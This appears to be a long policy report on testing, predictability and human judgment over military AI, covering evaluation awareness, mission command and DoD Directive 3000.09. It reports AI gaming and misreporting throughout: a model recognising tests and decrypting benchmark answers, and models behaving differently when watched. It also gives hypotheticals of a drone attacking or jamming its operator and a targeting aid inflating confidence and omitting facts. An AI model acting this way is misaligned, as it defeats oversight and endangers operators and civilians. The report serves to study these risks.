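Anthropic's audits also suggest that awareness of being tested increasingly affects what its models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, reviewers using interpretability tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the card gives little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Testers need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a reliability estimate.

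A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a test of its skill at finding information on the web, then found and decrypted the answers. Those answers were not evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test does not solve the problem, because a model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that separated test questions from ordinary conversations in all six open models they examined, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses contained no sign of this awareness. Distinguishing standard test questions from casual chat is easier than distinguishing a realistic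 exercise from combat. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to follow a harmless programming habit more often in tests than in use. When they removed every detectable mention of a test from one model's reasoning, a gap of 7 percentage points between tests and use remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65 points.

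These studies suggest that models often recognize tests, but that the effects on their behavior are inconsistent. The OpenAI results are reassuring in one way, since a system that does worse in tests than in use is safer than its test record suggests. But a gap in either direction means that the tests did not resemble use. A simple guidance program cannot recognize a test, although it too may do better on a familiar range than in a real city. Concern about recognition is greatest for the large general-purpose models that armed forces now want for planning, analysis and control of other machines. Such models may easily recognize military tests, because safety rules require cleared airspace, extra instruments and unoccupied targets.

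### One model in a hundred drones

The reliability formula multiplies the chances of separate successes, which is correct only if they are independent. Suppose that 100 drones each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a mission. On average, one drone fails per mission, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that no drone fails and practically no chance that all of them do. If all 100 run the same model and react identically to the same situation, there is a 99 percent chance that none fails and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. A commander can plan around losing one drone, but losing 100 may decide a battle. The individual drones are equally reliable in both cases, so the hazard rating needs to cover the fleet as well as the single aircraft. Agents that communicate can also pass misbehavior to one another, which makes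 failures even less independent.

Shared software also reduces the value of a long test. If testers fly 300 trials but use only ten different situations, and every copy reacts to a situation in the same way, they learn little more than they would from ten trials. Using a different situation in each trial would teach them more than using a different aircraft. Ten successes demonstrate a reliability of only 74 percent at 95 percent confidence.

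Strictly speaking, 299 successes also apply only to the version of the model that was tested, so a developer that updates its model every month would need to repeat the tests every month. In practice, testers can reasonably carry over some evidence when a change is small and they understand it. Peralice's comparison shows why this is risky with AI models. A test of Fable 5.1 would have suggested that the extra line hardly matters, but the next version responded strongly to it. One sentence in a model's instructions may change its behavior more than a new engine part changes an aircraft's. The enemy will also change, and will look for conditions that the testers left out.

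### "As required" by whom?

Reliability tests don't check whether the requirement itself is right. If the officials who write it get it wrong, a reliable system will consistently do the wrong thing.

Suppose Hamilton's drone had to destroy at least 90 percent of the missile sites it found. The obedient drone in the earlier example would fail because it destroys seven sites out of ten, while the drone that kills its operator would pass because it destroys all ten. Even if an official added rules against attacking friendly forces and property, the drone could still jam the operator's link. Each new rule excludes only a method that somebody thought of, and developers face the same difficulty when they write a reward.

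Officials wrote bad requirements long before AI, and armies received equipment that met the specification but was little use in the field. Unlike a truck, a model trained on rewards may, in effect, search for ways to satisfy the wording of its specification. CNAS warns that a model trained to write analysis may learn to produce the appearance of rigor. If a contract asked for cited sources and stated levels of confidence, such a model could supply both and still mislead its readers.

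A badly chosen requirement can make the problem harder to find. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning sometimes includes explicit statements of intent to deceive or to get around an instruction. CNAS cautions that if a ministry rejects any model whose reasoning contains such statements, it could encourage developers to train the statements away and leave the behavior in place.

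A better requirement for the drone would cover how it treats the operator as well as the result. The drone would have to obey every refusal, even if that meant missing its quota, and leave the operator able to refuse. Testers can check that, but they would still need trials that the drone did not recognize as tests.

### What realistic tests and monitoring can catch

Defenders of military testing can reply that competent testers don't rely on 299 identical trials alone. Operational tests can include an opposing force that tries to defeat the system. The services then field the system in stages and continue to monitor it. The Air Force is following this pattern with its uncrewed combat aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes the YFQ-42A firing an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert as part of a phased program. The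 test followed a similar one of Anduril's aircraft in July and came before a validation event planned for December.

The reply is strong for failures that are frequent and visible. The drone that fails in 20 percent of real missions could pass any number of tests that it recognizes, but it has only about an 11 percent chance of completing its first ten real missions without a failure. After 14 missions, the chance is below 5 percent. The Air Force would probably discover the problem quickly if it first sent a few such drones on missions where a failure would do little damage. The same approach exposed the Volkswagen cars, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between evaluation and real use for its agents. CSIS recommends that developers combine realistic tests with monitoring and incident reports after deployment, because no laboratory can test every context.

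Monitoring is much weaker against rare disasters. If a system fails once in 1,000 real missions on average, observers would need to monitor 2,995 missions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, and the first failure might be catastrophic. Monitoring also depends on somebody recognizing the failure. A drone crash is obvious, but the results of biased advice from a planning system may look like bad luck. A system that behaves well only under scrutiny may also pass a closely watched first stage.

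The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) anticipated much of the defenders' argument. It called for designers to make a system trustworthy for its missions and to give people a straightforward way to tell during use whether it is "operating reliably and within its envelope of competence", so that they can act if it is not. This would help when a vision system encounters fog. It would help less when a system has a wrong goal, because the system may pursue that goal while operating within its competence. The people watching would also need to know whether the system is still following its orders.

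Testers can also build trials from recordings of real missions, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. Li and colleagues recommend measuring how easily models recognize each test and publishing that score beside the result. A commander could then give less weight to a clean record on a test that models easily recognize. All of these measures need skilled staff and access to data from the field.

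### The Pentagon's capacity to test

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed or went into service without adequate testing, and made it independent of the services that buy the weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he described some of its work as redundant and said it slowed weapons deliveries to troops. Former senior officials replied that the Defense Department would lose critical independent oversight.

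The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The figures in its table add up to 89 authorized civilian positions at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Members of Congress gave a higher starting figure of 126 in a letter to Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. The number of programs the testing office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, but it found that the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

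According to the letter, Hegseth's order ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's raw test data, and staff lost access to the central collection of that data for about two months. Without such records, nobody can compare how an AI system behaved in tests with how it behaves in use. The letter also cites GAO's finding that the services may be using rapid acquisition routes to avoid operational testing. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the main rapid route.

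Outsiders can see less of the office's remaining work. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the office has removed all its public reports from its website. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money.

More cuts may follow. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document, shows $336.1 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal year 2026 and a request for $112.4 million in 2027, a two-thirds cut. The department wants total spending on research, development and testing to rise from $210 billion to $344 billion over the same period. Congress had not passed the 2027 defense bills when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them in August.

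The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of one of those bills would also require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could supply some of the evidence from real use that tests cannot.

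## Can a military accept an unpredictable system if it follows the commander's intent?

Testers want a system to behave in use as it did in trials. Many armies, however, give their officers a purpose and let them choose the means, so headquarters often cannot foresee what an officer will do. A commander who knew that a machine shared the purpose might accept the same unpredictability from it. Whether that is wise depends on what "predictable" means and on why giving officers this freedom works.

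### Predictability, accuracy and understanding

In 2020 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of predictability and understandability in military AI. UNIDIR wrote in its announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), that both terms were central to the debate on autonomous weapons but that their meaning was still unclear.

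A system is technically predictable if it performs as well in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do on a particular mission. A search drone that finds 95 percent of hidden vehicles in every trial and every deployment is technically predictable, but its operator may be unable to predict which street it will search next.

Accuracy is narrower than predictability. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarizes a UN webinar held in May 2026, where one panelist described accuracy as the percentage of correct answers on a test set, which is informative only about situations like those in the set. In the weapons debate, predictability means anticipating how a weapon will function in all the circumstances in which people expect to use it. A ministry that treats the two as the same may buy a system for its test score and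 find that it is less accurate in combat.

A system is understandable if people can tell why it did something. An operator may be able to predict that a warning system will sound an alarm when it detects a certain radar pattern without knowing why its neural network reacts to that pattern. A patrol robot that chooses its route by rolling dice is easy to understand but hard to predict.

In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues apply predictability to both correct and incorrect results. They warn that a system with no detectable errors may still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends this concern to large language models, whose behavior can be hard to predict even when they function as designed, although thorough evaluation reduces the problem.

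An action can therefore be good or bad whether or not it was foreseen. The table gives an invented example of each combination, using the operational sense of predictability.

| | Pursues the commander's goal | Pursues a different goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions are predictable** | A mine-clearing robot drives up and down a marked lane and stops on command. | A supply planner trained to maximize tons delivered always sends heavy cargo to the nearest depot, and field hospitals run short of blood. |
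| **Actions are unpredictable** | A reconnaissance drone takes a new route on every flight, finds the enemy's guns and stays inside its assigned airspace. | A cyber defense agent scored on how few alarms occur keeps finding new ways to silence them. |

The supply planner is predictably misaligned. Once its staff notice, they can work around this by ordering blood separately, whereas the cyber defense agent's staff would have to discover a new trick each time. The reconnaissance drone's unpredictability is an advantage because an enemy who could predict its route could ambush it. However, staff can place a system in the table only if they know its goal. A supply planner that had so far handled only heavy cargo would look as dependable as the mine-clearing robot.

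### Forecasting the outcome without the moves

Alignment researchers argue that the outcome a capable system reaches may be easier to predict than the actions it takes to get there. *Belief in Intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a poor chess player facing Garry Kasparov, a former world champion. The player cannot guess Kasparov's next move but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict which turns the driver will take but still expects to get there. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, also describes having less confidence about a system's exact actions and more confidence about their outcome.

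A system's actions can be much harder to predict than their outcome. Suppose a drone passes 20 junctions on its way to a target and can go three ways at each. It then has about 3.5 billion possible routes, so an observer who can only guess has almost no chance of picking the right one. The observer may still be 95 percent sure that the drone will arrive, because the drone corrects its course after every detour.

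This forecast depends on knowing the goal. Suppose a commander is 90 percent sure that a drone has the intended goal, and the drone achieves its goal, whatever that is, 80 percent of the time. If a drone with a different goal never produces the intended result by accident, the chance of that result is 72 percent. Raising the drone's success rate to 99 percent raises the chance to about 89 percent, and even a drone that always achieved its goal would raise it only to 90 percent.

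In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any human, even knowing its final goal. The proof is that anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be equally smart, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. At most, this proof rules out perfect prediction of a superhuman system, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-random forecasts. A commander may also need to know only what a system cannot do, for example that an unarmed drone cannot fire a missile, however smart it is.

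Yampolskiy also argues, more importantly for an armed force, that many paths lead to any desired state of the world and most of them are unsafe. Chess does not show this problem because every legal move is acceptable. In war, a drone may achieve its goal by flying through a civilian air corridor or destroying a dam. A forecast of the outcome covers only what the goal includes, so a commander also needs limits on how the system reaches the goal.

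### Mission command among people

Mission command is the military practice of giving subordinates a purpose and letting them decide how to achieve it. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *ADP 6-0* (2019) bases the practice on the view that no plan can account for everything in war, and that the people closest to events often understand them best. The Army therefore accepts uncertainty and allows for unpredictability. In the 19th century, the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke promoted an early version, *Auftragstaktik*, which required leaders to adapt to the situation as they saw it, even if that meant departing from earlier orders.

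The commander's intent sets the limits of this freedom, within which subordinates may use their initiative. It states the purpose and the desired end state, and may list key tasks. The manual's historical example is a letter of April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman showed that he understood the wider purpose by promising in his reply to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks.

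The freedom an army gives subordinates depends on the operation. According to the manual, air assaults and river crossings may need tight control because many units must act together, while a pursuit leaves much more room for initiative. Commanders also consider the level of risk, legal and ethical ambiguity, and how far they trust the subordinate. These considerations are also useful for machines. A commander might let a drone choose its own route in a pursuit across empty desert, but not at a river crossing where helicopters and artillery shells share the air, because an unexpected turn there could kill friendly crews even if the drone's goal were right.

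### What soldiers share and machines may lack

In C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), Ben Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether it can survive when algorithms take over choices from individuals. The article also raises the question of whether machines pursue objectives as people would. Several things make people likely to pursue an objective in the same way as each other, and an AI system has only some of them.

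The Army traces trust partly to a common education, a shared doctrine and a common professional language. A language model can do well on these, because it can learn every manual and its developers can shape its behavior more directly than an academy shapes a cadet's. But soldiers also have a lifetime of common experience that isn't in any manual, so a lieutenant knows without being told not to block the road that the battalion's ambulances use.

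Repeated training and shared danger also build trust, because soldiers see one another uphold their values when doing so requires sacrifice. If an enemy destroys a drone, the model that controls it survives in other copies, so exposing the drone to danger does not show commitment the way a soldier's risk does. However, a machine does not abandon its mission out of fear or exhaustion, or seek revenge for a dead friend.

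Soldiers who do not share the commander's purpose still have reasons to serve it, because they may lose a promotion or face a court-martial if they ignore orders. Nobody can imprison a model, although developers can retrain or withdraw it. If the threat of retraining did influence a model, it might behave well during supervised tests only to avoid being retrained, which would make those tests unreliable. Contracts and liability can still put pressure on the company that built the model, but that works only if the company knows how to correct the model.

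Sherman's reply to Grant may be the easiest part of mission command to transfer to AI. An AI system can restate its orders, submit a plan and answer questions before it acts, so the commander can easily correct misunderstandings. This is a better test of whether the system understands the commander's purpose than of whether it will pursue that purpose.

To be aligned, a machine must follow the commander's intent as well as model it, a difference that is easy to miss in discussions of machine "understanding". *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which applies the principles of mission command to uncrewed vehicles, accepts that a machine cannot understand a mission as a person does, but argues that it can have a functional model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent. Such a model may well be enough for competent planning, but an enemy officer who captures the orders also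 gains one, and will use it to defeat the operation.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University are more skeptical. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they wrote that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately, though they offered no test of this. In a later essay, *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025), they called unanticipated behavior that exceeds the commander's intent "insubordination by algorithm." The phrase fits a drone that attacks its own communication tower, but not every surprise, since Sherman could surprise Grant without disobeying him.

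### Turning intent into instructions

Engineers have tried to write intent in a form that machines can use. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (2022) represents intent as goals and constraints, and describes a program that learns to extract them from ordinary language. *Meaningful Human Command* calls for a machine-readable encoding of actions, constraints and intent. A developer can check such an encoding, but it leaves out any part of the commander's intent that nobody thought to include.

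Agents built on language models could fill the gaps in a commander's orders themselves. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes a $100 million prize that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in January 2026 for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic expects such software to use language-model agents, which can interpret a new goal in the middle of an operation. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appears.

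Each sub-goal is another interpretation of what the commander wanted. If an agent divides an order into ten sub-goals and has a 95 percent chance of preserving the intent in each, it has only about a 60 percent chance of preserving the intent in all ten, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Human staffs also distort orders as they pass them down, which is one reason the Army wants subordinates to understand the intent of commanders two levels up. An agent should likewise check each sub-goal against the original purpose as well as the step before it.

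### An order to hold a bridge

Suppose a commander tells an uncrewed force, "Let no enemy vehicle cross the bridge before 1800." The commander wants a friendly brigade to cross the same bridge at 1900 and counterattack. The force could blow up the bridge, which would certainly stop the enemy, or block it with armed vehicles, which would work 90 percent of the time. Demolition is the better way to carry out the literal order, but it would certainly defeat the order's purpose because the brigade could not cross.

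The commander could add a rule against damaging the bridge. The force might then mine the roadway, obeying both instructions but still stopping the brigade. The rule could also become harmful if the brigade were defeated at 1700 and enemy tanks were about to break through, because the commander would then probably want the bridge destroyed. Telling the force about the counterattack would work better than adding the rule, provided the force could also recognize when the counterattack was no longer going to happen.

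When the force is unsure, it may do best to ask. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that the counterattack will go ahead. Blocking the bridge works 90 percent of the time if the counterattack goes ahead and is useless if it doesn't, so continuing the blockade has a 72 percent chance of doing what the commander needs. If asking takes ten minutes and leaves an 85 percent chance of carrying out whichever plan is right, the force should ask. It can't ask if the enemy is jamming the radio, so the commander needs to decide beforehand what the force should do when it is unsure.

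Longer orders would not remove the problem. The Army advises that a statement of intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down must be able to remember it. It can be short because those soldiers use their own judgment to fill in what it leaves out. A machine could remember 50 pages, but it would still need judgment when two pages conflicted or none covered the situation.

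### Matching a machine to a person's judgment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried to align machines with the way particular people make hard decisions. In announcing its In the Moment program, DARPA (2022) pointed out that two experienced leaders may make different decisions in the same situation. The program began with battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. Turek (2024) of DARPA defines "trust" in the program as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA (2023) selected some contractors to measure the attributes that shape human decisions. It selected others, including the software company Kitware, to build algorithms that match those attributes.

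*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low value of some attribute, such as risk aversion. The attributes came from earlier literature and interviews with triage experts. *ALIGN* (2025) shows how changing a system's target attribute levels can change its decision. In one scenario, the patients include a thief and a person who had tried to stop the thief. A system set to a high level of "moral desert" gave priority to the person who had intervened, on the grounds that this patient had more moral merit.

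Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method in which a language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a formula picks the option whose rating is closest to a target. Suppose the attribute is moral desert and one of two patients is a thief. The model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other patient first at 0.9. With a target of 0.8, the formula picks the other patient, but if an operator changes the target to 0.2, it picks the thief.

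The program's evaluation team tested whether people prefer a system that decides as they would. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical personnel. The team measured four of each participant's attributes, including a tendency to favor patients from one's own unit and a concern for personal safety. It then showed participants decisions by systems set close to or far from their own attributes, and by a baseline system with no such setting. When forced to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, participants chose the aligned system 85 percent of the time, the program's target for its second phase. But the correlation between alignment and trust ratings was only about 0.22, so differences in alignment accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust.

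These results show that engineers can adjust a model toward the way a person makes decisions, and that people notice. The forced choice does not show how many medics would have preferred to decide themselves. The alignment score measures whether the system makes similar choices in similar dilemmas, so a system with a different goal could score well if that goal called for the same choices. These limits matter more in the second phase, which began in April 2025, because Kitware describes its aim as delegation without a human in the loop. Kitware gives the new subject as cybersecurity.

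A system that closely matches a person can also reproduce that person's faults. If it is matched to a medic who favors comrades, it will favor them too, although the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. The program's managers recognize that choosing what the system should match is part of the problem. DARPA (2025) told contractors in a notice that experts disagree and that it needed to understand "what to align to".

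Commanders also disagree with one another. In the bridge example, a colonel defending the near bank might want the bridge destroyed while the general planning the counterattack wants it intact. The chain of command settles most such disputes among people, and a machine could likewise give priority to the higher commander's purpose. But a subordinate who disobeys the colonel by appealing to the general's purpose is relying on a personal interpretation of what the general wants. An armed force that accepts this from an officer it has known for 20 years may reasonably refuse to accept it from software it received last month.

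### Unlawful orders and obedient machines

Following the commander's intent is not enough if the intent is criminal. In US military law, obeying orders is no defense if the accused knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. A sailor told to fire on shipwrecked survivors must refuse. Army doctrine also expects subordinates' decisions to be ethical as well as consistent with the commander's intent.

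Giving a machine the same duty is difficult because unlawful orders are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 orders are unlawful, and a system refuses 90 percent of them but also refuses 1 percent of lawful orders. For every 10,000 orders, it will correctly refuse 9 and wrongly refuse about 100. Commanders who find that more than nine refusals in ten are mistaken will probably want to switch the feature off. An enemy could also cause more wrongful refusals by faking evidence that a lawful target was a hospital.

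These numbers are a reason to make the machine's refusal provisional. The system could hold fire and send the order to a second officer or a legal adviser, who would review about 109 cases in 10,000. That would be a modest workload for planned strikes, but the review would often take too long for defense against an incoming missile. The system should also remain under human control while it refuses. A drone can prevent a possible crime by declining to fire while still accepting an order to land. If it locks out its commander after judging an order unlawful, it has taken over the weapon on the basis of a judgment that may be wrong.

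A machine with no ability to refuse would avoid false alarms, but it would be as dangerous as the person giving the orders. A leader who orders a massacre normally needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, delay or report it. Perfectly obedient machines would remove that obstacle and leave fewer people to hold responsible afterwards. In the Army's doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates must answer to them for how they use that authority. A machine cannot answer for anything in that sense, so the responsibility would stay with the commander who gave the order and the people who chose to give that commander such a weapon.

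## Would "appropriate levels of human judgment" stop a misaligned system?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the weapons' use of force. The directive can limit the damage from a weapon with the wrong goal because it also requires limits on where and when the weapon fights. It gives much less protection against software that advises the commanders and operators, and much of that software falls outside the directive.

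### What the directive requires

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase about human judgment. It adds the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI and a working group to support reviews.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if an operator only has to activate it and it can then choose and attack targets on its own. Some autonomous weapons let an operator supervise and override them. A semi-autonomous weapon is supposed to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive bans none of these and does not require a person to approve each shot. In *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news outlet NOTUS, a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has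 always been in the loop". That may describe US practice, but the directive does not require it.

The directive does require realistic testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". Tests must give enough confidence that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

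Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before fielding, they must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

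The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that explains the reason (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The review also does not apply to purely semi-autonomous weapons, or to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles.

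These exemptions depend on how people intend to use a weapon. Tan notes that some weapons can operate autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A weapon would need the review if its owners intended to use its autonomous mode. If nobody intends to use that mode, the weapon may avoid the review, even though a misaligned system by definition departs from people's intentions. It then matters whether the operator's approval is enforced by a lock outside the model or only by a line in the model's instructions.

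### Would a wrong goal count as a failure?

The directive defines failure as a loss of intended functionality or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". Its list of causes includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, lost communications, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention goals that a system learned in training.

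Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone shows why the omission matters. Its trainers did not intend what it did, so a lawyer could call that a failure under the word "intended" in "intended or designed". But an engineer working through the listed causes might never look for this failure, because no part had broken and no enemy had interfered.

The directive's other main term, "unintended engagement," is better suited to misalignment. It means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The definition depends on the result, not the cause, so the drone's attack on its operator counts whether a sensor fault or a learned goal produced it. The directive aims to reduce such engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, and it states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never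 firing.

But a misaligned system can do harm without using unwanted force. It could jam its operator's radio, hold back a warning, or persuade a commander to choose the target it favors. In the last case, the commander would have intended the attack, so it would be an unintended engagement only if it caused excessive damage.

The rules for testing updates also fit older software better than large AI models. Testers must examine each new "operating state", or mode, of the system, and changes to the table of possible moves between states may require testing the whole system again. A weapon with four modes has at most 12 possible moves between them, and a team can check them all. A language model's behavior depends on everything it has read during a task, so in effect it may enter a new state with every message. Testers could still group similar situations, but they would have to guess which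 differences affect the model's behavior.

### Why "judgment" instead of "control"?

In a 2018 working paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the United States explained why it preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator who approves a weapon's recommendations by reflex has control over every strike but exercises little judgment. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing an automated weapon, such as one that steers itself onto a target more accurately than a person could. The paper described the main issue as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which is close to what alignment researchers want.

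Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, reads the phrase the same way. It requires wider human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A person might study an area, decide that it holds no civilians and release a weapon that chooses its own targets there.

Critics of autonomous weapons often prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group wanted users to have accurate information, predictable technology and a real chance to intervene in time. Tan considers the phrase as ambiguous as the American one. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made it more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons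 of the people who design and deploy it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and its moral significance.

Their condition about reasons comes closer to requiring alignment than the American phrase does. It would rule out Hamilton's drone even if the drone had an off switch, because the drone did not respond to its operator's reasons for refusing a strike. But they offer no test for the condition, and a drone that behaved well only under supervision would appear to meet it.

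Britain's 2022 defense AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean live supervision or limits that people set in advance. NATO's 2021 principles for AI ask for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for the ability to switch off systems that show unintended behavior. The Pentagon's principles require the same things in almost the same words. "Involvement" is the weakest of these terms, since a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it. All of them describe what people must be able to do, but only the philosophers' version also describes what the machine must respond to.

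### What falls outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Armed forces are likely to use many of their most capable AI models in these areas. The cyber defense agent that silences alarms, from the earlier table of predictable and unpredictable systems, is exempt as a cyberspace capability. The supply planner that leaves field hospitals short of blood is exempt because it is not a weapon. An unarmed reconnaissance drone is also exempt, even if its reports determine what an armed aircraft attacks.

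It is less clear whether the directive covers decision-support systems, which analyze, recommend or rank options for a human who formally decides. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators and prioritizing selected targets. A program that did this on board a drone would come under the directive, but the same program could be treated as ordinary software if it ran on a server at headquarters and sent its list to several units. Tan finds it unclear how to classify AI agents that plan and propose military actions, and notes that in the war with Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon was fired.

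Other rules do cover these systems. A commander who approves a strike must obey the law of war however the recommendation was produced, and the Pentagon's AI principles apply beyond weapons. But this directive does not require the three senior officials to approve a headquarters program, and none of its tests apply to such a program.

### A recommendation from data to approval

Suppose a headquarters wants to weaken the enemy's artillery in an area with 400 enemy vehicles and guns. It uses an AI system whose developers rewarded it in training each time an officer approved one of its recommendations. The system has learned to seek approval, which usually coincides with finding useful targets. The example covers one day of its work.

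The system first requests drone flights over open roads, where vehicles are easy to identify, but requests few over the woods where the guns are hidden. The plan looks reasonable to the officer who schedules the flights. When the pictures arrive, the system labels what they show and states its confidence. Officers approve more targets when confidence is high, so the system has learned to report 90 percent confidence in labels that are right only 70 percent of the time.

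It then ranks the 400 and sends the top 20 to the officer who approves strikes, each with a summary, a proposed weapon and an estimate of the risk to civilians. Most of the 20 are trucks standing alone, which officers seldom question. One summary omits that the latest picture is nine days old.

The officer reads all 20 summaries, rejects four and approves 16. The officer exercises real judgment, but over only 5 percent of the possible targets, because the system has already excluded the other 380. The officer also judges each case on evidence the system collected and summarized. Afterwards, the system drafts the report on what the strikes achieved, and its developers use the 16 approvals to train the next version.

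All 16 strikes could be lawful and hit what the officer meant to hit. None would then be an unintended engagement, although the headquarters would have used its missiles on trucks. The commander would probably notice within days that the enemy's guns were still firing. A bias with less visible effects, such as a slight preference for targets near towns, could go unnoticed for much longer. Officers would be more likely to find it if they regularly checked a random sample of the excluded targets, using the original pictures instead of the summaries.

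### How well do people check machines?

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control when AI recommends targets and shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). NOTUS says that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran that year. That is one attack every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the approvals equally and worked without a break, each would have had about 29 minutes per attack. Staff probably prepared many of the targets in advance, so the actual time per attack could have been longer.

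US forces also mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school in the first days of that war. NOTUS reports that the school had been labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Outdated data is a different problem from misalignment, but in both cases the approving officer depends on labels.

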